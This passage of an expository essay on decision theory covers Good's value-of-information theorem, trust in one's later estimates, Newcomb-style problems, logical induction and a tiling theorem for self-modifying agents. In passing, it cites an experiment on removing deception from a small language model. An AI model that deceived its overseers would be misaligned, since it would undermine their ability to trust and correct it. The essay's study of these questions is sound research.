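Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. An agent that waits can fit its act to what it learns, instead of choosing one act in advance for every case. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the agent learns. For example, if the risky option were worth either 0.9 or 0.6, the agent would take it in both cases and gain nothing by finding out which.

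The gain also depends on how uncertain the agent is. If it assigns probability *p* to the risky option being worth 0.9, finding out first is worth 0.4 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. That is 0.2 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.04 when *p* is 0.9.

Others had reached the result before Good. Ramsey proved a version of it in a note from the 1920s, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), which remained unpublished for decades. Torsell (2024) finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

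### What the theorem assumes

The proof is short because its premises do much of the work:

- **Learning is free.** The agent gives up no money, time or effort for the evidence.
- **The options stay open.** After learning, the agent can still do everything it could have done before, with the same results.
- **Present estimates equal expected later estimates.** What the agent now thinks an act is worth is the average of what it expects to think later.
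- **The payoffs do not depend on waiting.** An agent that waits faces the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as one that decides at once.

Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film as an example of an option that doesn't stay open. Costello has to keep a match dry until the two of them need it, but he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

The agent must also expect its later self to choose the act that then looks best. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst act. In the example above, this person would take the safe option when the risky one was worth 0.9 and take the risky one when it was worth 0.1. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, less than deciding now.

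Finally, the agent needs exact probabilities. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) notes that the theorem fails when they are imprecise. The stallholder, for example, had no probability for the wholesaler's honesty, and ordinary updating would lead her to refuse the offer she had planned to accept. By her own standard, she would do better to bind herself to accept before he calls.

### When to trust a later estimate

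The third premise, about present and later estimates, matters most for an agent that wants to think longer, because thinking doesn't usually end in a neat piece of evidence that the agent could have described beforehand. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain about what it has observed. Skyrms goes further and says nothing about what causes the change of belief. He requires only that the agent regard the change as learning, which for a statement *q* means

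$$
P(q \mid \text{my later probability for } q \text{ is } r)=r.
$$

If the agent learned now that it would later give *q* a probability of 0.8, it would give *q* that probability immediately. Skyrms states this condition for the agent's later probabilities as a whole, and shows that Good's theorem then holds even if the agent does nothing but think. The condition also implies that the agent can't know in advance that thinking will move it to a particular new probability, because it should then have that probability already.

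Ulysses doesn't satisfy the condition. In Skyrms's telling, the Sirens change his beliefs as well as his desires, so he stops thinking the rocks are dangerous. If he learned beforehand that this would happen, he would still believe the rocks were dangerous. He therefore has good reason to have himself tied up before the song begins.

Could an agent get by with less than this, and require only that its later estimates match its present ones on average? An example in Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, shows that it couldn't. Exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5. It can bet on either one, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or leave the choice to an "expert" who always gives the true statement a probability of only 0.2:

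| True statement | Expert's probability for A | Expert's bet | What the expert expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | B | 0.6 | −1 |
| B | 0.8 | A | 0.6 | −1 |

On average, the expert gives A a probability of 0.5, as the agent does. But the expert loses every time, while the agent would break even on average by choosing for itself. If this expert were the agent's later self, waiting would be a mistake, even though the later self would always expect to win.

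Matching averages aren't necessary for trust either. Suppose another expert gives A a probability of 0.9 when A is true and 0.2 when B is true. The average is 0.55, not 0.5, but this expert leans towards the truth in both cases, so the agent should be glad to let it choose.

What the agent needs, according to Dorst and colleagues, is a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

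$$
E\bigl(X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \text{ is at least } t\bigr)\ge t.
$$

If the agent learns that the expert's estimate is at least some value, the agent's own estimate must then be at least that value. Dorst and colleagues prove that the agent meets this condition exactly when, for every decision, it expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing for itself. The condition is equivalent to the one Skyrms uses if the expert is certain of its own probabilities, but weaker if the expert is unsure of them. A later self that has thought for longer, but only for a finite time, may well be unsure in this way.

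The condition must cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. In another of their examples, the agent gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. Learning that the expert is at least *t* confident of any statement about them would make the agent at least *t* confident of it too. An option pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three possibilities respectively. The expert would accept it whichever possibility is true, but the agent expects it to lose 0.26. So an agent can trust its later self on every yes-or-no question and still have reason not to let it decide.

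### Paying not to look

The premise that payoffs don't depend on waiting is false in Newcomb's problem. Suppose again that the predictor lets the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing, and that the predictor is still right 99% of the time about people who look.

A policy-evidential agent knows that if it looked, it would take both boxes, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. It therefore expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it takes one box without looking, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

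Good's theorem would give a different answer, because it uses the same probabilities on both sides of the inequality. If the box had a 0.99 chance of being full whether or not the agent looked, looking would be worth

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000,

which is $1,000 more than taking one box without looking. But the plan to look and then take both boxes is itself evidence that the predictor left the box empty. It lowers the probability of a full box to 0.01, and the agent loses far more from this than it gains from the extra $1,000.

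A causal agent wouldn't pay anything. It takes both boxes in either case, so looking neither helps nor harms it. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory whenever the evidence bears only on the state of the world and doesn't change how much the agent values the outcomes.

The evidential agent would pay to avoid learning what is in the box because it can't rely on its later self to keep to the plan of taking one box. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid looking, since it would take one box even after seeing the million. The evidential agent therefore loses money because of what it would do after looking, not because of the knowledge itself.

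Thinking can have the same effect as looking. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, studies an evidential agent that learns about its own beliefs and desires as it deliberates. Let *p*₁ be its probability that the box is full if it takes one box, and *p*₂ the probability if it takes both. One-boxing is better by

$$
(p_1-p_2)\times\$1{,}000{,}000-\$1{,}000,
$$

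so the agent takes one box as long as the gap between the probabilities is above 0.001. At the start the gap is large. But if the predictor went by the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent comes to know these fully, its act tells it nothing more about the box. The gap closes, and the agent takes both.

Huttegger explains that the agent in an earlier model by Skyrms could get stuck halfway because it stopped thinking as soon as the two options looked equally good. In Huttegger's model, the agent keeps learning about itself and ends up taking both boxes. This result depends on how well the agent can know itself. If the predictor knows something about how the agent chooses that the agent can't discover by thinking, some of the gap may remain, and the agent may still take one box.

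An evidential agent that expects its thinking to end this way has a reason to stop early. If the predictor is just as accurate about agents that think to the end, such an agent expects $11,000, while one that decides quickly expects $990,000. Skyrms notes that evidential theory may imply that an agent should not adopt a policy of deliberating until its choice is stable, for the same reason that it implies the agent should not look.

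### Uncertainty about unfinished calculations

An agent that only thinks gets no new data from the world. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic already has everything she needs to work out whether 8,633 is prime, but she may not know the answer until she has tried some divisors. This is computational uncertainty, which some of the literature calls logical uncertainty.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about arithmetic. The rules of arithmetic imply that 8,633 is 89 × 97, so anyone certain of those rules should already give "8,633 is prime" a probability of zero. A common argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who broke them a set of bets that looked acceptable but lost money in every case. As Demski and colleagues explain, this argument assumes that the bookmaker knows only what the bettor knows. A bookmaker who has factored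 8,633 can win money from a bettor who hasn't, but only because she has done more arithmetic.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 as a standard for agents that haven't finished calculating. It requires that the agent's beliefs be hard to exploit, not that they be impossible to exploit. The standard is defined using a market in contracts that each pay $1 if some mathematical statement is true. The price of a contract is the agent's probability for the statement. The traders are programs with limited running time, and the agent must set prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the prices repeatedly failed to reflect a pattern that a quick program could find, a trader could make such profits from it. An algorithm that meets this standard is called a *logical inductor*.

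A logical inductor's probabilities improve as it computes for longer, but the logical induction criterion guarantees little about them at any particular moment. Demski and colleagues warn that its early beliefs can be almost anything. At each moment, it has also assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements.

An updateless agent can plan for ordinary observations, but it can't plan for every result of its own thinking. If the risky option's value is on the agent's list of possible observations, the agent can adopt the policy "take the risky option if it is worth 0.9, otherwise take the safe one". That policy is worth 0.7 before the agent learns anything, so planning ahead does as well as deciding later. Appel calls such observations plannable. But the agent also has to calculate how good its policies are, and the results affect its choice even though no policy covers them. It could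 add them to its list, but the list would then be much longer, and comparing the longer policies would take new calculations, whose results would also need to be added. At some point, it has to let its later self respond to results it didn't plan for.

### The argument for thinking longer

Appel adapts Good's argument to this situation. Write *N*(*a*) for the expected utility of deciding on act *a* now. Write *L*(*a*) for the estimate of *a* that the agent will have later if it waits, and *E* for its present expectation. For every act *a*,

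$$
E\bigl[\max_b L(b)\bigr]\;\ge\;E\bigl[L(a)\bigr]\;\ge\;N(a).
$$

The left inequality holds because the highest later estimate is at least as high as the later estimate of any one act. The right inequality is the critical premise that choosing an act now is worth no more than the value the agent expects to assign to that act after waiting. The chain holds for every act, including the one that looks best now, so the agent expects the best later estimate to be at least as high as the value of deciding now.

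According to Appel, logical inductors come to prefer thinking longer for this reason, if they choose from a small enough set of acts and some further assumptions hold. The argument holds only if the agent's present expectation equals its expectation of its later one, which is true of a logical inductor only in the limit. An inductor that has just started, and so has the most to learn, may therefore have no good reason to wait.

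Appel considers the critical premise the most doubtful part of the argument. If all of Good's premises hold, *E*[*L*(*a*)] equals *N*(*a*), and the premise is true. If waiting reduces what every act is worth, the premise is false and no longer guarantees that waiting is at least as good as acting now, but waiting can still be better. In the example with the safe and risky options, suppose that each loses 0.1 of its value while the agent thinks. Waiting is then worth 0.6, compared with 0.5 for acting now.

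The same reasoning applies to a simple case of self-modification. If an agent's later self would normally choose between the two options immediately, making it learn the risky option's value first would raise expected utility by 0.2. The agent would therefore have good reason to make that change, regardless of the theorems about forced acts.

### An opponent who sees only present commitments

The critical premise fails if somebody responds to a commitment the agent makes now but can't work out what the agent will do later. Suppose the agent is selling a painting it doesn't want to keep, and the buyer is a simple program that can read a binding contract. If the agent has bound itself to accept no less than $80, the program pays $80. If the program finds no contract, it makes a single final offer of $50.

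Committing now to a price of $80 is worth $80 to the agent. If it waits, the program offers $50, and holding out for $80 will then get it nothing. So for this act, *N* is $80 and *E*[*L*] is zero. The agent will accept the $50, and thinking carefully about the offer can't recover the other $30.

A program that could predict the agent might make the contract unnecessary. If it predicted that the later self would refuse $50, it would offer $80 even without a contract, and the agent could take its time without losing money. So the case for committing early depends on the program being able to read a contract but not predict the agent. If the buyer could also bind herself, each side would have a reason to do so first.

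### Predictably bad judgement

Appel's other exception is a later self that will predictably misjudge the consequences of its acts. *Reflection and Disagreement* gives the example of Bob, who expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive perfectly. He can reasonably doubt now that he will be fit to drive then.

Suppose that a taxi costs $20 and an accident would cost Bob $10,000. Early in the evening, he puts the chance of an accident at 1%, and he expects to put it at 0.01% by midnight:

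| | Value by Bob's estimate now | Value by his estimate at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Drive home | −$100 | −$1 |
| Take a taxi | −$20 | −$20 |

If he keeps his keys, he will drive, which he now values at −$100. He should give them away and take the taxi.

However, the critical premise is true in this case. Neither act is worth more to Bob now than he expects to think it is worth at midnight, so the argument implies that his best midnight estimate, −$1, is at least as high as −$20. This is true, but only because the midnight estimate is wrong. The argument shows that the agent will later *think* it is doing at least as well. To conclude that it really will, the agent must also trust its later estimates in the sense that Dorst and colleagues define. Bob doesn't, since learning that he will value driving at −$1 wouldn't raise his current estimate to −$1.

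A later self that is too gloomy does violate the critical premise. Suppose someone values a job offer at 0.6 and her present job at 0.5, but knows that after a sleepless night she will value the offer at only 0.2. The premise fails because she values accepting the offer more now than she expects to later. If she waits until morning, she will turn it down and keep a job that she now values 0.1 less than the offer.

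Bad judgement has to be fairly common before it outweighs the benefit of learning. Suppose that in the case of the safe and risky options, the later self picks the worse option with probability *q*, whatever it learns. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *q*) × 0.7 + *q* × 0.3 = 0.7 − 0.4*q*,

which is more than 0.5 as long as the later self makes mistakes less than half the time. An agent therefore shouldn't bind itself merely because it can imagine its later self going wrong.

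### The cost of thinking

Even a reliable later self uses time or energy to think, or misses chances while it does. Reasoning about how much to reason is called metareasoning, and its basic rule is to continue only while the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the losses from further thinking.

Suppose the agent can't find out the risky option's value all at once. Each hour of thought gives it an independent hint, which is right 75% of the time, about whether the value is 0.9 or 0.1. Each hour also costs 0.015:

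| Hours of thought | Chance that its best guess is right | Value before costs | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.600 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.638 | 0.593 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.659 | 0.584 |
| 7 | 93% | 0.672 | 0.567 |

If the agent has to choose the number of hours in advance, three is best. More hours never lower the value before costs, as Good's theorem implies, but each improvement is smaller than the one before, while the cost per hour stays the same.

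The agent can go wrong by looking only one hour ahead. A second hint either agrees with the first or cancels it out, so on its own it can't improve the choice. An agent that considered only the next hour would therefore stop after the first, with a plan worth 0.585, even though the second hour makes the third useful. The agent does better still if it thinks for two hours and continues to a third only if the hints disagree. It makes the same choices as if it always thought for three hours, but needs only 2.375 hours on average, so this plan is worth about 0.602.

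Skyrms makes a similar point about the whole process of deliberation. If free information is always available and the agent can put off its decision for any finite time, Good's theorem seems to favour waiting a little longer at each moment. But an agent that always waited would never act, and the theorem only compares deciding now with deciding later. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate each way of deliberating as a whole, including the chance that it won't lead to a decision.

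Some problems can trap an agent in this way even if it isn't trying to wait. In one of Skyrms's examples, a very good predictor has hidden money under three shells, and the agent may take what is under one of them:

| Predicted choice | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

The agent is not allowed to choose at random and will be killed if it tries. Suppose a causal agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to pick shell 2 or 3, and very unlikely to pick shell 1. Shell 2 then looks worth about $105 and shell 3 about $60, so it leans towards shell 2. But as it becomes more confident that it will pick shell 2, it also becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, which makes shell 3 look better. When it is two-thirds sure of picking shell 2, both shells look worth about $73, so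 it gets stuck, and it gets nothing if it never decides.

Choosing at once would have been better. The $105 estimate is too optimistic if the predictor is as good as the agent believes, but even a correctly predicted choice of shell 2 pays $10. The agent could instead look for a choice that still seems best once it has made it. Only shell 1 passes that test, and it pays 10 cents.

Skyrms suggests a time limit with a default as one remedy. If the agent hasn't settled on an act by then, it chooses at random, with the probabilities it has reached. With the shells, the default would have to be a particular shell. The agent also has to be able to set the limit with little thought, because working out the ideal amount of thought is itself a calculation and could take longer than the original choice. Huttegger leaves out the time and effort of deliberating to compare the best versions of causal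 and evidential theory, but he cites an account by Brad Armendt in which a rational agent may stop deliberating when time, effort or other constraints require it.

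## Self-trust with limited computation

An agent that leaves a decision to its later self relies on calculations it hasn't done yet. Demski and colleagues handled this by assuming that the agent already values its unknown later choice at least as highly as the best option it can name. Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result for a logical inductor, which has to learn how good its own choices are as it computes. Appel wrote up the proof and listed the obstacles to extending it.

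### Acts, pasts and rescaled utility

The agent chooses act 0 or act 1 on each of infinitely many turns. Its utility is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole sequence of acts. A program can compute this utility to any precision. The utility is also continuous, which means that enough early acts determine it to within any given margin.

On turn *t*, the agent takes act 0 if

$$
E_t\,U(\text{past},\,0,\,\text{self})\;\ge\;E_t\,U(\text{past},\,1,\,\text{self}),
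$$

and otherwise takes act 1. Here *E*ₜ is its expectation on that turn, and "self" stands for whatever its own algorithm will choose from then on. The agent can refer to those later choices without having worked them out.

The traders whose bets set the inductor's probabilities also receive a list of the agent's past acts. After 20 turns, there are more than a million possible pasts, and a fast program may be unable to recompute which one occurred. Without the list, the traders might never find the contracts about the agent's actual situation, because a logical inductor assigns probabilities to every kind of mathematical statement and nothing directs it to the few that describe that situation.

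Utility also has to be rescaled. Suppose that the right act on turn *t* adds 1/2ᵗ to the total. By turn 30, a mistake lowers the total by less than a billionth, so even a foolish agent would expect almost no gain from choosing differently. Appel compares each option with the act the agent actually takes. He divides the difference in utility by twice the most that acts from that turn onwards could change the total, then adds ½. In this example, if the agent takes the right act, that act scores 0.5 and the wrong act scores 0.25 on every turn.

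### What Eisenstat proved

Let *B* be a program that quickly computes an act for each turn from the turn number alone, such as "always 1" or "alternate". The agent could let *B* choose its acts for a fixed number of turns and then resume control. Eisenstat's theorem shows that, given an assumption about how the agent values its own choices, its expected gain from letting *B* choose shrinks to zero or becomes negative as the turns go by.

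By this result, an agent with enough experience sees no advantage in using a simple rule to choose its next actions in advance, and can leave them to later selves who will have computed for longer.

The proof adds one step at a time. Write *V*(*k*) for the agent's present expectation if *B* chooses the next *k* acts and the agent chooses after that. The aim is to show that

$$
V(0)\gtrsim V(1)\gtrsim V(2)\gtrsim\cdots,
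$$

where ≳ means "at least as high, apart from an error that vanishes as *t* grows". For the first inequality, the proof assumes that the agent values choosing for itself as highly as the specific act it will choose. By the agent's own rule, that act looks at least as good as *B*'s.

For each later inequality, the agent considers what it would think after *B* had already chosen *k* acts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
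V(k)&\approx E_t[\text{later estimate of choosing for itself}]\\
&\approx E_t[\text{later estimate of the specific act it will choose}]\\
&\ge E_t[\text{later estimate of }B\text{'s next act}]\\
&\approx V(k+1).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first and last lines hold because, in the limit, a logical inductor's expectation matches its expectation of its later expectation. The argument for thinking longer relies on the same property. The second line again assumes that choosing is worth as much as the specific act, this time after *B* has interfered with the past. The third line applies the agent's rule on the later turn.

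All of this holds only in the limit. Setting every probability a logical inductor assigns on its 23rd turn to zero would still leave it a logical inductor, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular turn.

### Valuing a choice before making it

Suppose the agent thinks its best act is worth 0.7. The assumption requires it to also expect 0.7 from choosing, before it has worked out which act it will choose. This must hold after its actual past and after any past that differs only in the last few acts. The last three acts have 8 possible versions, and the last ten have 1,024. The agent's estimates must also converge at a rate that a fast program can bound. Otherwise, no trader could be sure of profiting from the agent's mistakes about its own later estimates.

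This assumption plays the same role as Faith in Joint Argmax. There is some reason to expect it to hold after the actual past. If the agent valued choosing less than it valued its best act, a trader could buy contracts on choosing, sell contracts on the best act, and collect the difference when the agent took that act. This reason is weaker after an altered past, in which the agent is in a situation its own choices wouldn't have led to. Appel also doubts that an agent should need to translate "I choose" into a specific act whenever it thinks about the future.

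The assumption fails completely in an environment that simulates the agent and gives it 0 if it does what the simulation did and 1 if it does anything else.

| Option | Value according to the agent |
|---|---|
| Act 0 | 1/2 |
| Act 1 | 1/2 |
| Whichever act it chooses | 0 |

The agent can't predict which act the simulation will perform. If the agent thought act 0 was more likely, act 1 would look better and the agent would take it. A trader could then profit by betting against the agent's forecast, so its probabilities approach 1/2 for each act, and each act looks worth about 1/2. But the agent also knows that the simulation will perform the same act it does, so it values choosing at 0.

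The agent would therefore prefer to hand control to a program that always takes act 0. If the environment kept simulating the original agent, this change would help, because the program would score 1 on about half the turns while the original agent would always score 0. A tiling theorem shouldn't rule out such a change. But if the environment simulated whichever program was in control, the new program would also score 0 every time.

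The causal agent that played the game with two closed boxes lost every round while expecting to win. The inductor also loses, but it predicts its losses correctly. It can't avoid them because its rule compares only specific acts and doesn't use its accurate estimate of what it will get from choosing.

### Obstacles to a more general result

Eisenstat's agent has a utility function that takes only acts as input, which makes it a causal agent and leaves out predictors that respond to it. The agent can't come to want to be a one-boxer here, because nothing it does would change a prediction.

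An agent that is certain it will take a $5 note can reach absurd conclusions about what would happen if it took a $10 note instead. Leaving out predictors lets Eisenstat's agent avoid this problem by inserting "take the $10 note" into the function and calculating the result. The agent can also recalculate what it should have done on earlier turns and learn from acts it never performed.

Most agents can't do this, because they see only the results of what they actually did. Logical inductors that never explore become accurate about their usual acts but can remain badly wrong about acts they avoid. Appel considers the problem especially serious when an agent thinks about rewriting its own code, which it may never have done. An agent that has always acted quickly may likewise have little evidence about how well it would choose after thinking longer.

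Appel shows that the proof works only for about as many steps as the agent remembers explicitly. Suppose the agent remembers only its last five acts, and summarises everything earlier as "I acted as I usually do". It considers letting *B* choose for eight turns. By the seventh, it would have forgotten the first of *B*'s acts and would assume that it had chosen that act itself. Its estimate would then be for a past in which *B* took over later than it really did, so the present self can't use that estimate to judge the plan. An agent that plans to think for a long time therefore also needs to remember whatever it will need to judge the result.

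The theorem also compares the agent only with programs whose acts it could work out for itself. *B* can't depend on its surroundings or on the inductor's probabilities, because the proof has to replace "whatever *B* does" with a specific act. An agent can't make that replacement when it is considering a successor that thinks longer, which is the situation the Vingean principle is about. So Eisenstat's result gives the agent a reason not to delegate its choices to a simple rule, but it doesn't establish whether the agent would delegate them to a better thinker.

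Trust also doesn't extend over a number of steps that grows with time. Each step adds an error, and the sum of these errors may not shrink over time even though each error does. If the error on turn *t* were 1/*t* per step, ten steps on turn 1,000 would add up to 0.01, but 1,000 steps would add up to 1. The assumption also has to hold for more altered pasts as the plan gets longer. Suppose the agent needs one more condition to hold on each turn, and the *n*th condition takes 2ⁿ turns to become approximately true. On turn 1,000, the agent needs 1,000 conditions to hold, but only nine do.

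Appel compares this to a swimmer who wants to reach an island that keeps moving away. She is confident she would reach it if she kept swimming, but she stays on land because she isn't sure she would keep going at every stroke. If she gave herself an independent 99% chance of continuing at each stage, she would have a 90% chance of completing 10 stages, a 37% chance of completing 100, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 1,000. Similarly, an agent that plans to keep thinking until the answer is clear must trust itself to continue at each stage and to act at the end.

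### Choices that are evidence about each other

Eisenstat's agent inserts acts into a function, so it never treats one of its acts as evidence about another. A UDT 1.0 agent can, as did the one that prepared for a task in the morning and did it in the evening. Careful work was worth 0.9 with preparation and 0.2 without, and quick work was worth 0.8 with preparation and 0.1 without. But the agent's beliefs about itself linked careful work with no preparation and quick work with preparation, so it compared 0.2 with 0.8 and worked quickly.

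The correlation doesn't have to be perfect to reverse the choice. Let *x* be the probability that the agent has prepared if it works carefully, and *y* the probability that it has prepared if it works quickly. The two options are worth

- Careful: 0.2 + 0.7*x*
- Quick: 0.1 + 0.7*y*

Quick work looks better as soon as *y* exceeds *x* by more than 1/7, or about 14 percentage points:

| Chance it prepared, if careful | Chance it prepared, if quick | Value of careful work | Value of quick work |
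|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Preparation matters seven times as much as care in this example, so a small difference in probability is enough to reverse the choice. If care mattered more than preparation, no correlation could reverse it. For example, if careful work were worth 0.9 with preparation and 0.8 without, and quick work were worth 0.7 and 0.6, then even unprepared careful work would be better than prepared quick work.

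Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on what causes the correlation. Suppose an assistant does the preparation, but only for people she expects to work quickly. An agent disposed to work carefully would then usually find nothing prepared and get 0.2, while one disposed to work quickly would get 0.8. The numbers are the same as in the original case, but working quickly is now the better policy, for the same reason that taking one box is in Newcomb's problem. In the original case, the agent makes both choices itself. It could get 0.9 by preparing and then working carefully, and only its beliefs about itself prevent it from doing so.

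Accurate self-knowledge might remove such beliefs. In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that a decision problem is a poor test of a theory if it gives the agent wrong probabilities about its own situation. He asks for *calibration*, meaning that the agent's probabilities after an observation should match how often things happen when an agent with its decision procedure faces the problem. For instance, a calibrated agent that knows it will smoke because it follows CDT can't also believe that its smoking is evidence about whether it has the lesion, even if smoking might be evidence for other people.

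But calibration doesn't correct the agent with the task. The agent prepares every morning and works quickly every evening, as it expects to. It also believes that careful evenings follow unprepared mornings, but it never skips preparing, so no observed frequency contradicts this belief. As Demski points out, EDT can't assign a value to an act of probability zero. A rule against choosing such acts would let whoever sets up the problem force any choice by giving every other act a probability of zero.

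His preferred remedy is to give the agent a "trembling hand", so that it performs every act with at least a small probability. Suppose the agent prepares on 99% of mornings and occasionally works carefully by accident, whether or not it prepared. It then learns that 99% of its careful evenings follow preparation. Careful work is worth 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.893 and quick work is worth 0.793, so the agent switches to careful work.

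This works only if the accidents are independent of the morning's choice. If tiredness sometimes makes the agent skip its preparation and then work slowly and carefully, its experience will confirm its mistaken view of careful work.

### Learning to trust one's choices

Demski thinks giving up calibration makes sense only in exchange for more realistic guarantees about what an agent can learn. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the unreviewed draft that the numbers in the task example come from, attempts to provide such guarantees for the third theorem of Demski and colleagues. It assumes that the agent's errors about its own choices shrink on average, whereas the original theorem assumed exact self-knowledge.

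The draft is unsigned, but its author is probably Eduard Kapelko. It appears on the website of a mathematics doctoral student who calls himself Ed and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects, and Kapelko wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), an experiment on removing deception from a small language model. The draft is also undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025.

The agent in the draft follows *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). Ordinary theories of rational choice assume that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation, which leads to contradictions if its environment contains a description of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues instead consider efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends acts and predicts a reward. Their rational agent tests every such hypothesis infinitely often and follows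 those whose recommendations earn the high rewards predicted.

In the draft, a hypothesis recommends a pair of acts, one for each of two observations. Suppose a hypothesis recommends preparing and then working carefully, which is worth 0.9 on average, and promises 0.89. Each test earns an average of 0.01 more than promised, so the hypothesis's record keeps improving and the agent can't keep rejecting it. Eventually, the agent must expect at least 0.89 from its own choices. It also can't keep expecting more than it gets, so its average reward must reach at least 0.89. The same argument works for any promise below 0.9, so the average reward approaches 0.9.

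The agent can also be wrong about whether its later act will be part of the best pair, and about whether its later self will follow the expected procedure. The draft bounds each kind of error and shows that a rewrite can look better than the best harmless act by at most the sum of these bounds. If the bounds were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the limit would be 0.04. The draft then argues that all these errors shrink to zero on average if the agent's estimates track the rewards it receives and no quick program can exploit its probabilities.

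An agent can keep making mistakes forever even if its average error tends to zero. For example, it might badly overvalue a rewrite on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That is only 20 mistakes in the first million turns, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. Such mistakes matter more for rewrites than for ordinary acts, because the agent may be unable to undo a rewrite.

### Two ways to handle the correlation

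The draft's main argument assumes that one response tells the agent nothing about the other, and that some act is best whatever the other response is. It also assumes that the agent's best act, counting rewrites among the options, is harmless, which is very close to what the theorem was supposed to prove. The argument then proves only that the agent's estimates will come to reflect an assumed fact about the true values. The author's claim that this "closes the task of weakening omniscience completely" when responses are independent is therefore too strong.

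The author offers two ways to do without independence. One allows correlated responses but requires the agent's chosen act to be best whatever the other response is. The agent can check this condition using its own estimates. In the task example, the agent chooses to work quickly, which is worse both with and without preparation, so the condition fails and the guarantee doesn't apply. The author accepts that the best arrangement overall may also fail the condition. This version still assumes that the best act is harmless.

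The other way is for the agent to commit to trying every pair of acts infinitely often, but more and more rarely. For example, it could explore on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 turns, it would have explored 100 times, 25 for each of the four pairs in the task example. It would learn that preparing and then working carefully brings 0.9, whatever it used to believe about careful evenings. The proof for this version doesn't assume that the best act is harmless.

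If each rewrite forces only one response, and is worth as much as its harmless version followed by that response, the agent doesn't have to try any rewrites while it explores. It can learn a rewrite's value by trying two ordinary acts, the harmless version and then the response, which avoids the problem of having no evidence about rewrites.

However, the exploring agent avoids the bad correlation as UDT 1.1 does, by evaluating its two acts as a pair, so it has the same trouble with the number of combinations. It also needs to face the same problem repeatedly, and the author notes that an agent that faces it only once can't use this method.

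A predictor who responds to the agent's policy creates a further difficulty, because the proof assumes that each pair of acts has a constant average reward. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the reward for taking one box depends on how often the agent does so, so rare experiments wouldn't reveal what a policy of always taking one box would earn.

When several agents that learn in this way interact, they can also converge on many different strategies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which game theorists call a folk theorem. The rule that each agent should follow hypotheses whose promises are fulfilled therefore doesn't determine how the agents treat each other.

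The draft also offers little help to an agent deciding whether to think for longer. In Eisenstat's proof, the present self considers what its later self will estimate. In the draft, the agent uses its estimates from the same turn to value both forcing an act and leaving the choice open. This avoids beliefs about later beliefs and so removes a source of paradox, but it leaves the later self's extra thinking out of the comparison. The draft does not settle what happens if a successor forms its own estimates, which may disagree with those of the agent that created it.

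## Whether the earlier or the later self's beliefs should decide

An agent whose later estimates differ from its earlier ones needs a rule for which to act on. An updateless agent acts on the earlier ones. This is easy enough with an ordinary coin, because the agent can have sensible beliefs about the coin before it lands. But an agent that is still calculating formed its earliest beliefs before it had worked anything out. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". If its probabilities are nearly arbitrary, the commitments an agent would make based on them are nearly arbitrary too.

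### A mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Before she knew the digit, she decided to ask the agent for $10 if it was even. If it was odd, she would pay the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid her had it been even. She now reports that the digit is even and asks for the $10.

Someone who hasn't calculated a digit of pi is in much the same position as someone waiting for a coin to land, even though the digit, unlike the coin's result, could never have been different. She would value a policy of paying at $45, as she would with a fair coin. In *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power, Appel suggests that the agent should pay with the digit for the same reason as with the coin.

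He doesn't think it should pay if the predictor uses the third digit, because anyone who knows that pi starts with 3.14 knows that this digit is a 4. It is hard to say which other digits should be excluded. A child who knows pi only as far as 3.14159 might want to commit to paying on every later digit, even those she goes on to memorise. If she pays only on digits she doesn't know when the predictor asks, learning more digits lowers her expected gain from such offers, and she may come to wish she had learned less.

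An agent can't avoid the problem by going back to its first beliefs. Suppose its first guess, made before any calculation, is that the trillionth digit is 95% likely to be even. Paying is then worth 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses to pay because of an arbitrary guess.

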